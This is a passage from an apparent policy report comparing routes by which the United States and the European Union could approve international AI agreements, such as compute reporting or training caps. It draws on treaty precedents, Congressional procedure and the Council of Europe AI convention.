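The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it. The Clinton administration had called off an earlier vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. The approaching deadline helped supporters in 1997, since the Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April with or without the United States, and American chemical companies faced trade restrictions if their country stayed out. Supporters also accepted twenty-eight conditions, including a ban on sending samples abroad, which Congress later wrote into the implementing act.

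The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". Republican leaders had left the treaty in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote at about two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but the Senate had fixed the timetable by unanimous consent, so a single objection could block a change. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small nuclear tests and that the United States might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable. Opponents of a compute cap would probably make similar arguments about hidden data centres and keeping an American lead.

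The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, eight months after it was signed. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, and it would have fallen short without the thirteen Republicans who voted for it. Before the vote, the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons. An administration seeking approval for an AI treaty might have to make a similar bargain, perhaps by offering more money for chip factories or for military AI below the treaty's cap.

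All three treaties dealt with weapons. A closer comparison for AI may be the Kigali Amendment, which restricts private companies by reducing the use of certain refrigerant gases. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. However, American manufacturers supported it because they had already developed substitutes, and Congress had passed the domestic law almost two years earlier. AI developers might support a treaty that only required reports, but they have no substitute for large training runs and would probably resist a cap on them much more.

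### Approval by both houses

Trade agreements usually go to both houses of Congress because the Constitution gives Congress, not the Senate alone, the power to regulate foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) counts sixteen comprehensive free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, all approved by both houses. For fifteen of them, Congress used "fast-track" rules, under which it set negotiating objectives in advance and promised to vote without amendments or a filibuster (prolonging debate to block a vote). The latest fast-track law expired in July 2021.

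An AI agreement can be approved by ordinary majorities in both houses, but without fast-track rules its supporters normally need sixty senators to end debate. That is only seven fewer than they would need for a treaty, and they must also win the House. With fast-track rules they would need fifty-one senators, or fifty and the vice president. The case for approving an AI agreement through both houses therefore depends heavily on whether Congress first agrees to such rules.

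Another advantage of this route, which matters more for AI than for missiles, is that the same bill can approve the agreement and impose its duties on companies, as the fast-track bills did for trade. That would avoid a delay like the eighteen months between the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force and its implementing act. A court would be unlikely to overturn the approval. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit arguing that the North American Free Trade Agreement was void without a two-thirds Senate vote, because it considered the choice of procedure a question for Congress and the president.

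Congress can also approve agreements before they are negotiated. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) gives the example of the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorises agreements on sharing electronic data for criminal investigations, but only with countries that meet detailed standards on privacy and civil liberties. An AI law could similarly authorise any reporting agreement that protected trade secrets and ran for a limited time. This might work well for agreements with allies, but Congress would be less likely to trust a president with an agreement with China before seeing its terms.

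The best precedent in arms control is from 1972, when President Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, to the Senate as an Article II treaty. He asked both houses of Congress to approve the other, the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. They did so with large majorities, and he signed their joint resolution on 30 September. In the resolution, Congress urged that any later treaty not leave the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union.

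The Interim Agreement shows that both houses can approve limits on a country's most important weapons. A five-year freeze on the size of training runs would resemble it in form. But the Interim Agreement was a stopgap alongside a full treaty, and the Senate has since tried to keep the power to approve arms control agreements for itself. When it consented to New START, it declared that the United States could make further significant arms reduction agreements only as Article II treaties. The declaration does not repeal any statute, but senators could cite it against an AI agreement that was not submitted as a treaty.

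In a 1996 opinion, which the Medical and Public Health Law Site reproduces, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress could authorise the president to substantially change American obligations under an earlier treaty, even an arms control treaty. If that is correct, an AI agreement that began as an Article II treaty would not need another two-thirds Senate vote each time the parties wanted to replace its threshold.

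### Would a compute cap limit armaments?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts how the United States can enter agreements that limit weapons. Its *Policy formulation* section in the U.S. Code prohibits any action, under that Act or any other, that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". The government may accept such limits only through an Article II treaty or with further legislation from Congress. Nixon's use of a joint resolution in 1972 fits this rule.

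The provision does not mention computers or software. A duty to report training runs would not limit anything, so it would almost certainly fall outside the provision. Whether a cap would fall under it is less clear, and probably depends on whether the cap covers the government's own training runs.

A senator could argue that a cap on private companies' training runs is arms control even if it exempts the armed forces, because the Pentagon buys its models from the same companies and the cap would hold back military systems too. That argument seems too broad, since it would also make an agreement on steel or jet engines arms control. A cap on the armed forces' own training runs is more plausibly arms control, because it would stop them from building, say, a more capable system for cyberattacks. The government could reply that a model is not a weapon until someone connects it to one. But the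 test ban treaty restricted experiments rather than weapons, and President Clinton still sent it to the Senate.

A cap might also be too high at first to be "militarily significant", if no military programme planned a training run above it. It could become significant within a few years as the armed forces trained larger models. A president who wanted to avoid Congress might therefore choose a high threshold and a short term, while one who wanted the agreement to last would be wiser to get legislation.

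Two further gaps in the wording could help a president who wants to act alone. The rule covers only actions that "obligate" the United States, so it appears not to restrict non-binding instruments. It also covers only actions taken under an Act of Congress, so a president might claim to be using his own constitutional powers instead. That claim would be weak for a cap on companies, because their business falls under Congress's power over commerce.

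### Agreements on the president's existing authority

The State Department recognises earlier treaties, statutes and the president's powers under Article II as sources of authority for executive agreements that receive no new vote. Since October 2023 it has had to publish which of these it relies on. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found, in a selection of these statements, that the department cites statutes most often and treaties least. The department has relied on Article II alone for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the one that established the Board of Peace. For these it gave a few words in brackets, such as "conduct of foreign relations", and did not explain how the power covered the agreement.

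The Supreme Court has upheld agreements of this kind mainly when presidents used them to settle financial claims between countries. Courts have said little about how far the power extends beyond that. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports, partly because Congress, not the president, regulates foreign commerce. Congress had already set a different procedure for restricting food imports, so it is unclear how the court would have ruled without that statute. A president's promise to share information the government already had would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but a promise that American companies would do something no statute required of them would be much less safe.

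Recent presidents have tested these limits in trade by making agreements without specific approval from Congress, citing general powers in existing statutes. The Biden administration signed a trade agreement with Taiwan this way in June 2023. Congress responded in August by passing a law that approved the agreement and required daily briefings and access to draft texts in any further negotiations. President Biden signed the law but stated that he would treat those requirements as non-binding where they infringed his power to negotiate. Congress could likewise accept the contents of an AI agreement while objecting to how the president made it.

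### Non-binding instruments and the Iran deal

The most important recent non-binding instrument is the nuclear deal that Iran reached with the United States and five other powers in July 2015. President Obama could agree to it without a vote in Congress, but he needed to suspend sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. The statutes let him waive the sanctions, and Congress used his reliance on those waivers to obtain a say in the deal.

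The Senate passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, and it became law in May 2015. It requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether binding or not. He may not relax the statutory sanctions while Congress reviews the agreement, which took sixty days for the 2015 deal. Congress can remove his power to relax them by passing a resolution of disapproval, but he can veto the resolution. The Congressional Research Service calls such laws "report-and-wait" frameworks.

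The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act let Congress examine the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and delay it for two months, but it made the deal far easier to approve than a treaty. On 10 September 2015, fifty-eight senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two short of the sixty they needed, so the deal survived. The forty-two senators who voted against were enough to protect the deal under the Act, whereas approving it as an Article II treaty would have taken sixty-seven votes.

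A similar law for AI would need to withhold some benefit that the president could not give the other side until Congress had finished its review. In an agreement with China, the obvious candidate is access to advanced chips. The president has wide discretion over chip exports, so Congress would first have to pass a law suspending any relaxation of export controls during the review. Congress would then see the text before China received any benefit from the agreement.

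Non-binding instruments can also rely on promises from companies. In the early 1970s the American government persuaded foreign steel producers to voluntarily limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce it. A dissenting judge thought it was really a trade agreement, since the two sides had bargained over exact quantities and expected each other to comply. Under the majority's reasoning, a US-China understanding in which laboratories voluntarily reported their FLOP counts would probably survive a lawsuit. It would also be equally unenforceable, so a company could stop reporting without breaking any law.

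### What presidents have to tell Congress

Starting in 1969, a Senate inquiry discovered military agreements that presidents had made without telling Congress. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it the text of every executive agreement within sixty days of the agreement's entry into force. Presidents could still avoid the Act by making non-binding instruments. In December 2022, Congress amended the Act to cover some of these.

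The State Department must now report each month on agreements and covered non-binding instruments that the government has just concluded, and again when they take effect. It must cite the specific legal authority for each and identify any new law needed to carry it out. It must also publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. The Act covers a non-binding instrument if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people the United States had deported.

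The largest exemption from the Case-Zablocki Act's reporting requirement is for non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements after three law professors, Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, sued for the information. If American and Chinese intelligence agencies made a non-binding agreement to exchange data on training runs, Congress might not hear of it through the Act.

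The State Department has reported one AI instrument to Congress, a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department cited the same authority for it as for every other non-binding instrument it reported up to July 2026. It described that authority in general terms, as the president's power to represent the nation abroad and decide how to conduct diplomacy. This description would fit any subject, so Congress learns nothing from it about the limits of the president's authority over AI.

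Unwritten understandings are another gap in the reporting rules. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The Case-Zablocki Act requires the government to put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act has no equally clear rule for non-binding oral commitments. If the two presidents left their understanding unwritten, the State Department could argue that it has no text to report.

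The department has also complied poorly with the duties that are clear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that 90 of them reached Congress late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. GAO estimated that the department published about 86 percent of the texts it should have, but only 53 percent on time. The department met the deadline for 78 percent of non-binding instruments, compared with 38 percent of binding agreements.

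The department blamed late submissions from other agencies, translation delays and administrative errors. It accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but rejected a proposal that agencies regularly confirm they have reported everything. Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, argues in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) that officials have little incentive to improve, because they build careers by negotiating agreements and gain nothing from reporting them. He believes compliance has worsened since the audit period ended. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a new memorandum with Iran. According to Hollis, it was unclear whether it did so under the Case-Zablocki Act or the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, two laws that give Congress very different powers.

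People outside the government may be able to enforce the Act in court. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, sued the department for publishing agreements late or not at all, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge reasoned that the publisher was injured by not receiving information that the law entitles the public to see. Judges often dismiss lawsuits over international agreements because the plaintiffs cannot show such an injury. Even if the publisher wins completely, the public would only be able to read the agreements and their legal justification, not vote on them.

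### The dispute over bypassing the Senate

Hathaway, who teaches at Yale, made the best-known case for replacing most Article II treaties with agreements approved by both houses of Congress in her 2008 article *Treaties' End*. She argued that the two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block agreements that most of the country's representatives support, and that the treaty process excludes the House. She considers approval by both houses more democratic, and thinks it creates more reliable commitments because Congress can approve and implement an agreement at the same time. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, considers the two forms legally interchangeable, particularly for foreign commerce.

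Critics answer that the Constitution describes one way to make treaties and that the framers made it difficult on purpose. The Cato Institute argues that requiring the consent of two-thirds of the Senate keeps American commitments few and meaningful. It wants Congress to return to Article II treaties or, failing that, to automatically cut off money for any agreement that the president reports late. On this view, the country has not really accepted an AI agreement that cannot win sixty-seven votes, and may soon abandon it.

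Bradley and Goldsmith have concentrated instead on presidents who act without either house of Congress. In a 2018 article, *Presidential Control over International Law*, they argued that presidents had come to dominate how the United States makes, interprets and leaves agreements, with too little supervision by Congress. Hathaway shares much of this concern. The three later wrote together about the failures of the reporting system, and Hollis credits their work with leading Congress to amend the Case-Zablocki Act. People on both sides of the argument about the two-thirds rule can therefore agree that a president acting alone should not bind the country to an important AI agreement.

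Bradley and Hathaway are also two of the three lead authors on the American Law Institute's draft. The draft calls the question of which agreements must go to the Senate "unclear and contested" and notes that presidents and Congress have mostly settled it between themselves. When courts get involved, they give weight to long-standing practice that both branches have accepted. No such practice exists for AI. A compute agreement with China would resemble arms control, where the Senate expects a treaty, but it would also regulate commerce, where both houses normally decide. The route chosen for the first agreement could therefore influence the route for later ones.

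Approval by both houses seems better for an agreement that regulates AI companies. Such an agreement will need a statute anyway, so making it an Article II treaty adds a two-thirds Senate vote, and the House must still be persuaded. The argument for a treaty is stronger when an agreement limits the armed forces, because senators who felt bypassed could obstruct it for years.

### One agreement by four routes

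Suppose that the United States and China agree to notify each other confidentially before anyone on their territory starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The agreement sets no caps and lasts five years. Such an agreement is plausible because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The table compares the four routes to approving the agreement in the United States.

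| Route | Votes needed | Likely time | Effect on American companies | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, plus both houses for the implementing act | Eight months to several years, then the act | None until the act passes, unless existing law is enough | High once the act is in place |
| Approval by both houses | A majority of the House; usually 60 senators to end debate | Four months at best | The same law can require reports and set penalties | High |
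| Executive agreement on existing authority | None | Days after signature | Only what existing statutes allow | Low |
| Non-binding instrument | None | Immediate | Voluntary reports, or reports that existing law already requires | Very low |

As an Article II treaty, the agreement would need many votes from both parties. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, which would make President Trump more dependent on Democrats. Approval would realistically take at least the eight months that New START took. New START's supporters could point to decades of earlier treaties with Moscow, but nobody has negotiated an AI treaty with Beijing, and senators would want to know how the United States could detect a training run that China had not reported.

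If both houses approved the agreement, one bill could create the reporting duty, set penalties and allow officials to share the reports with China. The bill would probably also revive the dispute over state AI laws, so approval would probably take longer than the four months the Interim Agreement took in 1972. The statute would be valuable even if the agreement failed. A later president could probably withdraw from the agreement, but companies would still have to report to the American government until Congress repealed the law.

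If the United States and China agreed to share reports on large AI training runs, an executive agreement could bind both countries within days. The president could cite his power over foreign relations as authority to make the agreement, and collect the reports under the Defense Production Act. But that Act's limits on disclosure might stop him from giving the reports to China, which would put the United States in breach of its main promise. A narrower promise, such as disclosing only the number of large runs each quarter, would be easier to defend in court but less useful to China.

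A non-binding instrument would avoid a legal breach. Laboratories could volunteer the information, and the two governments could start exchanging it the same day. Either government could stop at any time without legal consequences. The instrument would therefore suit a trial period in which each side checks the other's reports against its own intelligence. The results might help persuade Congress to vote for a stronger agreement.

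If an executive agreement capped training runs instead of requiring reports on them, the president would have no statute with which to enforce the cap on private developers. An executive agreement that capped military runs would probably also violate the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. The president could still announce a non-binding cap and apply it to the government's own projects, but he would have to ask private laboratories to comply or ask Congress to pass a law.

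## Approval in the European Union and the Council of Europe AI convention

The European Union can join treaties in its own name, and a treaty it joins binds both its institutions and its 27 member states. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure. The EU has used it for only one binding AI treaty, the framework convention that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. The Council of Europe is a separate, older organisation of 46 states, including every EU member, that promotes human rights and democracy.

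### Article 218 step by step

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first recommends negotiations to the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote. The Council decides whether to open talks and can give the negotiator instructions. The Commission normally negotiates, but the EU's foreign policy chief does if the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy.

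Waiting for an EU mandate can delay a treaty before it has a text. When talks on the AI convention began in 2022, the EU was still writing its AI Act, and the Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found from interviews that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

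Once the text is final, the Council of the European Union decides whether the EU should sign it, usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Under this rule, no single government can block the signature. For the AI convention, 24 governments voted in favour in August 2024 and three abstained, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the majority is calculated from all member states, not only those that vote.

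The European Parliament must then consent if the agreement covers a subject on which it legislates jointly with the Council, as it does for AI products sold in the EU. Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it. In July 2012, largely because of fears about internet freedom, it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39, although the EU and 22 member states had already signed. Parliament approved the AI convention in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The headline refers to signature, but the EU had signed eighteen months earlier, and the vote allowed it to ratify.

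Finally, the Council "concludes" the agreement, the EU's term for deciding to be bound by it. This usually takes another qualified majority. The EU can then deposit its instrument of ratification, as it did for the AI convention at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

| Step for the AI convention | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
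| Council authorises negotiations | November 2022 | – |
| Council of Europe adopts the text | 17 May 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
| Council authorises signature | 28 August 2024 | 3 months |
| EU signs | 5 September 2024 | 8 days |
| Commission proposes conclusion | 3 June 2025 | 9 months |
| Parliament consents | 11 March 2026 | 9 months |
| Council concludes | 21 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| EU ratifies | 15 May 2026 | 24 days |

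The EU took twenty months to ratify the convention after signing it, although the AI Act already contained most of the law the EU needed. Nine of those months passed before the Commission sent the Council a proposal. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of algorithmic progress that implies developers would need only about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability after twenty months.

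Before the EU concludes an agreement, any member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the text is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. This review can add years to the approval process. If the Court finds the text incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the negotiators change it or the member states amend the treaties.

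This happened to an agreement with Canada on sharing airline passenger data, signed in June 2014. Parliament asked for an opinion, and in July 2017 the Court ruled that parts of the text violated passengers' rights to privacy and data protection. The EU and Canada did not sign a replacement until October 2024. The same objection could apply to an AI agreement that passed training data to other governments, but it should not apply to one that exchanged only FLOP counts and the locations of data centres, because those include little personal data.

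### When the EU can act alone

Who must approve a treaty depends on which powers the member states have given the EU and which they have kept. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, for example, so it can conclude an ordinary trade agreement alone. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, it also has exclusive power to conclude an agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. Otherwise, one member state could promise outsiders something that undermined a law it shares with the other 26. The Court of Justice applies this rule when EU law already covers the subject of the agreement to a large extent, so each new EU law can widen the EU's power to make treaties.

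The European Commission relied on this rule for the AI convention. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the convention and the AI Act apply to largely the same people and activities, and that both exclude military, national security and research uses. The Council of the European Union agreed, and its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) declares that the EU has exclusive power to conclude the convention and that only the EU should become a party. The case for exclusive power would have been much weaker without the AI Act, which the EU adopted on 13 June 2024, four weeks after the Council of Europe adopted the convention and less than three months before the EU signed it.

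On many subjects, both the EU and its member states may act. The Council can then let the EU conclude an agreement alone or insist that the member states join too, which makes it a mixed agreement. An agreement must be mixed if part of it falls under powers that the member states have kept. Every member state normally has to ratify a mixed agreement before the whole agreement can enter into force. Governments often prefer mixed agreements even when the law does not require them, because each government gets a veto and its parliament gets a vote.

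Portugal disputed that the EU had exclusive power over the AI convention. In a statement attached to the vote on signature, it pointed out that the convention only partly excludes national security, because states may exempt their national security work on the understanding that this work still respects international law, including human rights law. Portugal therefore argued that the convention covers matters that the AI Act leaves out, and that the EU and the member states share power over it. The point is legally reasonable but seems minor in practice, since states must respect their human rights obligations with or without the convention.

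The dispute would be more serious for a stronger AI agreement. The Council's decision of April 2026 requires the EU to reassess the division of powers for each future agreement on AI and for any amendment to the convention. The member states therefore accepted an EU-only agreement for this convention, but not for AI agreements in general.

### Which AI agreements would need every member state

An agreement on reporting commercial training runs above 10^25 FLOP would probably not have to be a mixed agreement. Developers who sell in the EU already report such runs to the Commission under the AI Act, so an international duty to report them would affect common rules. The same reasoning should apply to tests of commercial models and limits on their release, because the Act already lets the Commission evaluate models and restrict them on the European market.

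The EU's authority over a cap on training is less certain because the AI Act does not limit how much computation a developer may use. The EU could try to adopt a cap under its power to harmonise the internal market, which it used for the AI Act. But in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising, because the ban did too little to improve the working of the internal market. An opponent of a training cap could similarly argue that the cap's real purpose is security.

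Inspections would give member states their strongest claim to a say in approving an agreement. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. If an agreement let foreign inspectors into every large data centre, including those of the armed forces and intelligence services, it would almost certainly have to be mixed, with both the EU and its member states as parties. Inspections of commercial data centres alone might not require this, since EU competition officials already search company offices, with help from national police if a company resists.

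The EU's decision on the AI convention shows how firmly governments defend their control over national security. It instructs the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at meetings of the convention's parties. Since the member states are not parties themselves, nobody at those meetings could speak for them on the subject.

Even an agreement that the EU concludes alone requires unanimity in the Council if it is mainly about foreign and security policy, so one government could block an AI agreement that resembled arms control. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament, in a resolution on AI, called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. However, the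 EU itself is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its member states are.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is a closer precedent for inspections. The thirteen EU members that then had no nuclear weapons signed a joint version in September 1998, together with Euratom, the European body that oversees civilian nuclear material. It needed approval from all of them and entered into force on 30 April 2004, five years and seven months after signing. The United States took more than ten years to bring its protocol into force. AI inspections would probably take longer for the EU to approve, because it now has 27 members and data-centre operators have no experience with international inspectors, whom nuclear operators in these countries had accepted since the 1970s.

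### What a mixed agreement can cost

The EU and Canada finished negotiating their trade agreement, CETA, in 2014. The Commission believed the EU could conclude it alone, but in July 2016 it proposed CETA as a mixed agreement because national governments wanted one. This gave nearly forty national and regional parliamentary chambers a role.

The first crisis came before signature, when the parliament of Wallonia, a French-speaking region of Belgium with about 3.6 million people, voted against the agreement on 14 October 2016. Under Belgium's constitution, the federal government needed the consent of its regions to sign. Wallonia objected particularly to the special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. The EU and Canada had to cancel a signing ceremony planned for 27 October. They signed three days later, after Wallonia had obtained a joint statement on how to interpret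 the agreement and a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice about the tribunals. The Court approved them in 2019.

Ratification has been much slower. The European Parliament consented to CETA in February 2017, and most of the agreement has applied provisionally since that September. At the end of 2024, ten member states, including France, Italy and Poland, had still not ratified it. The Cypriot parliament had voted against it in 2020 and the French Senate in 2024, but neither government had formally notified the EU that ratification had failed. The remaining provisions, including the investor tribunals, therefore still did not apply more than eight years after signature.

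The Dutch referendum on the EU's agreement with Ukraine shows that voters can also intervene after a parliament has approved a text. The agreement, among the EU, its then 28 member states and Ukraine, created closer political and trade ties. Both chambers of the Dutch parliament approved it in 2015, but opponents then collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum on 6 April 2016. Turnout was 32 percent, just above the 30 percent needed for a valid result, and 61 percent of those who voted, or about one in five eligible voters, rejected the agreement.

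The Dutch government did not ask the other parties to renegotiate the agreement. In December 2016 EU leaders adopted a decision confirming that it did not promise Ukraine EU membership or military protection. The Dutch parliament accepted the decision, and the agreement entered into force on 1 September 2017. The Netherlands has since abolished this type of referendum.

In both cases, governments overcame the opposition with a statement about what the text meant. This would be harder with a compute threshold, because a statement about meaning cannot change a number such as 10^24 FLOP. However, an AI agreement might provoke less opposition than CETA, since it would directly restrict only a few companies. Objections would be more likely if it also restricted data centres, because local and regional authorities often have planning powers over them.

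Negotiators can avoid some of these delays by splitting an agreement. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU could not conclude its trade agreement with Singapore without its member states, mainly because it included provisions on investor disputes and some kinds of investment. The EU and Singapore moved the investment provisions into a separate, mixed agreement. The trade agreement then no longer needed each member state's approval, and it entered into force in November 2019. Governments could put commercial reporting and testing in one AI agreement and inspections of government data centres in another. Reporting could then begin years earlier, but military projects would remain unchecked until every member state had ratified the second agreement.

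### What the AI convention's negotiators gave up for signatures

The Council of Europe's convention is less demanding than the treaty proposals on training. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. They must have measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy, provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and assess risks. They must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI. The convention sets no compute threshold and gives nobody a right to inspect a data centre. The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

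The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The first drafts, in 2022 and early 2023, covered both public and private actors. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. According to Hoxtell, Congress had not settled its own approach to regulation, and American officials did not want to act before it did. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American demand for flexibility, especially on private companies. Campaign groups warned that the treaty could become little more than a statement of principles.

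The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also prioritized wide participation over a strict text. They could accept a less strict one because the AI Act would bind companies in their own market whatever the convention required.

Article 3 of the final text contains the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party need only "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's main duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

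By October 2026 only three signatories had made such a declaration, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a record in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU and Norway will apply the main duties to companies, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The United States and the United Kingdom could sign without making this choice, so their signatures don't indicate what they would require of their AI developers.

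The convention also lets a federal government limit its obligations to fit the constitutional division of power with its states or provinces, provided that the convention still applies to the central government. This is the only reservation the convention allows. The federal government must inform the states about provisions within their powers and encourage them to comply, but need not compel them. The reservation would be useful to the United States, where Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. In an agreement on training runs, a similar clause could leave a gap wherever a federal government lacked the power to regulate data centres.

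The broadest exclusions are for security and research. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside the convention. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore probably not cover most training runs, and it would be hard to base a rule about releasing systems on it because it mostly applies after release.

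These exclusions also made the convention easier to approve. If it had covered military and intelligence systems, the EU could hardly have claimed exclusive power, and all 27 member states might have had to approve it too. Agreements on dangerous training runs would lack this advantage if they had to cover government projects to be credible. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* takes the exemptions as a sign that future UN talks on AI may not produce a binding treaty. That conclusion seems too strong for a modest reporting treaty but plausible for one that limits military AI.

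### Which ratifications are missing

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU was still the only signatory to have ratified when Overheid.nl's record was copied on 23 October 2026. Updates to the database can take up to a month to appear, according to its change log, so the record might miss a ratification from that October. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, also reported only the EU's ratification, based on the Council of Europe's own table as it stood in September.

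The treaty record contradicts claims on some websites that the convention is already in force. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed. Yet an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by these three countries, among others.

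The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 15 December 2026, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU's approval counts as one of the five ratifications the convention needs to enter into force, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and Article 30 of the convention refers to it separately from the member states. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications. Three must come from Council of Europe members, and the fourth could come from another member or from a signatory elsewhere, such as Japan.

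All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, and the convention allows them to sign and ratify it. EU law prevents this for now because the EU has claimed exclusive power to do so. If a government ratified on its own, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. Only nineteen Council of Europe members can therefore supply the three ratifications required from members. Fifteen of them have signed, but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not.

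The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention had the same condition and took two years and seven months to enter into force. The first five states to ratify it were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. Four of these are now EU members and could not ratify the AI convention themselves. Approval by the EU alone avoids 27 national procedures, but it also means that a treaty gets one ratification instead of a possible 27. Drafters of a future AI treaty could make up for the lost ratifications by counting the EU's as several.

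The EU has a plan under which its member states might join, but the plan cannot help the convention enter into force. The EU wants 27 votes at the Conference of the Parties, the body that will interpret the convention and discuss amendments. If it fails to get them, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the EU. France insisted on this when the EU signed, and warned that it would otherwise consider "all appropriate steps". The parties will settle the voting rules in the twelve months after the convention enters into force, so the EU cannot know whether it needs this fallback until other countries have supplied the missing ratifications.

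The EU's request for 27 votes may make some governments hesitate. If the EU and four states were the first parties and each state had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. Even if all 21 signatories ratified, it would hold 27 of 47. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any party could block the request. The EU might then bring in its member states as parties and obtain the same number of votes.

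### Why governments have been slow to ratify

Some of the delay is routine administrative work. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its government still had to analyse what ratification would require and align national law with the convention, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Five of the fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed did so only in or after May 2025, so their parliaments have had little time to consider the convention.

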